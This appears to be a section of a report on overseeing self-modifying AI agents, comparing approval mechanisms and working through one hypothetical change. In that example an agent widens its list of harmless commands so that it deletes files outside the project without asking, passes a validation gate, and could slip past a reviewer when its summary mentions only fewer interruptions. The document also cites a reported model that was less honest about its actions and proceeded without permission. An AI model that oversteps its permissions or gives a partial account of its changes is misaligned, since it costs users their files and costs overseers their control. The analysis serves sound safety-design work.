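| Capacity cap | A bound on everything the agent could become | Overfitting to reused tasks, when combined with a validation margin | The bound is valid for the whole set of versions | Required leads too large for most edits | Whoever sets the cap |
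| Edit limits | Which parts the change touches | Direct damage to protected parts | The boundary covers every route to those parts | Useful fixes beyond the boundary | Whoever administers the permissions |
| Formal verification | A proof of a stated property | Every violation of that property | The axioms and the stated property match reality | Most useful changes have no proof | Whoever writes the axioms and the property |
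| Human approval | A person's reading of the change and its test results | Whatever the person notices | The person has time, skill and honest information | Staff time and delay | The approver, or anyone who can relay a false approval |
| Outside approval | A change plan, a safety case or an assessor's findings | Breaches of agreed criteria, and problems that insiders overlook | The outsiders have enough access and independence | Delay and disclosure of confidential material | The regulator if the law requires approval, otherwise the developer |

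### One change under each form of approval

Suppose a coding agent has to ask its user before it deletes files outside the project folder. A candidate widens the list of commands that count as harmless, so the agent now deletes some of those files without asking and spends less time waiting for answers. On 1,000 held-out coding tasks, the candidate passes 660 and the incumbent passes 600. The candidate alone passes 110 tasks, and the incumbent alone passes 50.

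**The validation gate accepts the change.** The evidence is strong enough to pass a paired test even at the error allowance for the hundredth test under the Statistical Gödel Machine. This is not a statistical error, because the changed agent really is better at the measured tasks. To catch the change, the developers would have to add tasks in which the right action is to stop and ask. If the changed agent went ahead without asking in half of such tasks, a set of 20 would almost certainly reveal the problem.

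**A capacity cap does not help.** The cap limits only the variety of pass-and-fail patterns that the agent can produce, and a longer list of permitted commands adds little or nothing to that variety.

**Edit limits stop the change if the permission check lies outside the editable area.** In SEA, the harness proposer can adjust only a step limit, a threshold that forces the agent to start editing, and the strategy guidance, so it could not edit the list. New guidance could still steer the agent towards commands that the check does not catch. MOSS lacks this protection. In its reported experiment, the accepted fix changed the code that runs before each tool call, which is a natural place for a permission check.

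**Formal verification catches the change if someone has stated the right property.** Requiring a proof that the expected score rises would let the change through, but requiring a proof that the agent never deletes files outside the project without approval would block it. The second property is much easier to prove than general usefulness because it concerns a small piece of code.

**Human approval depends on what the reviewer sees.** A reviewer can easily miss a line added to a list in a 177-line change, especially if the proposer's summary mentions only fewer interruptions. An automatic warning whenever a change affects permissions would make the reviewer much more likely to notice. The new version runs normally, so MOSS's health checks would not trigger a rollback. A later rollback would not restore the deleted files.

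**Outside approval works if the change reaches the reviewers.** Under an FDA-style plan, a weaker permission check would fall outside the listed modifications, so the manufacturer could not use the plan to release it. Among AI developers, the closest real case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's own tests found this before release because they measured that behaviour directly, but they were examining a new model. If an agent edits its own harness on a customer's computer between releases, neither OpenAI's reviewers nor the embedded assessors would normally see the change.
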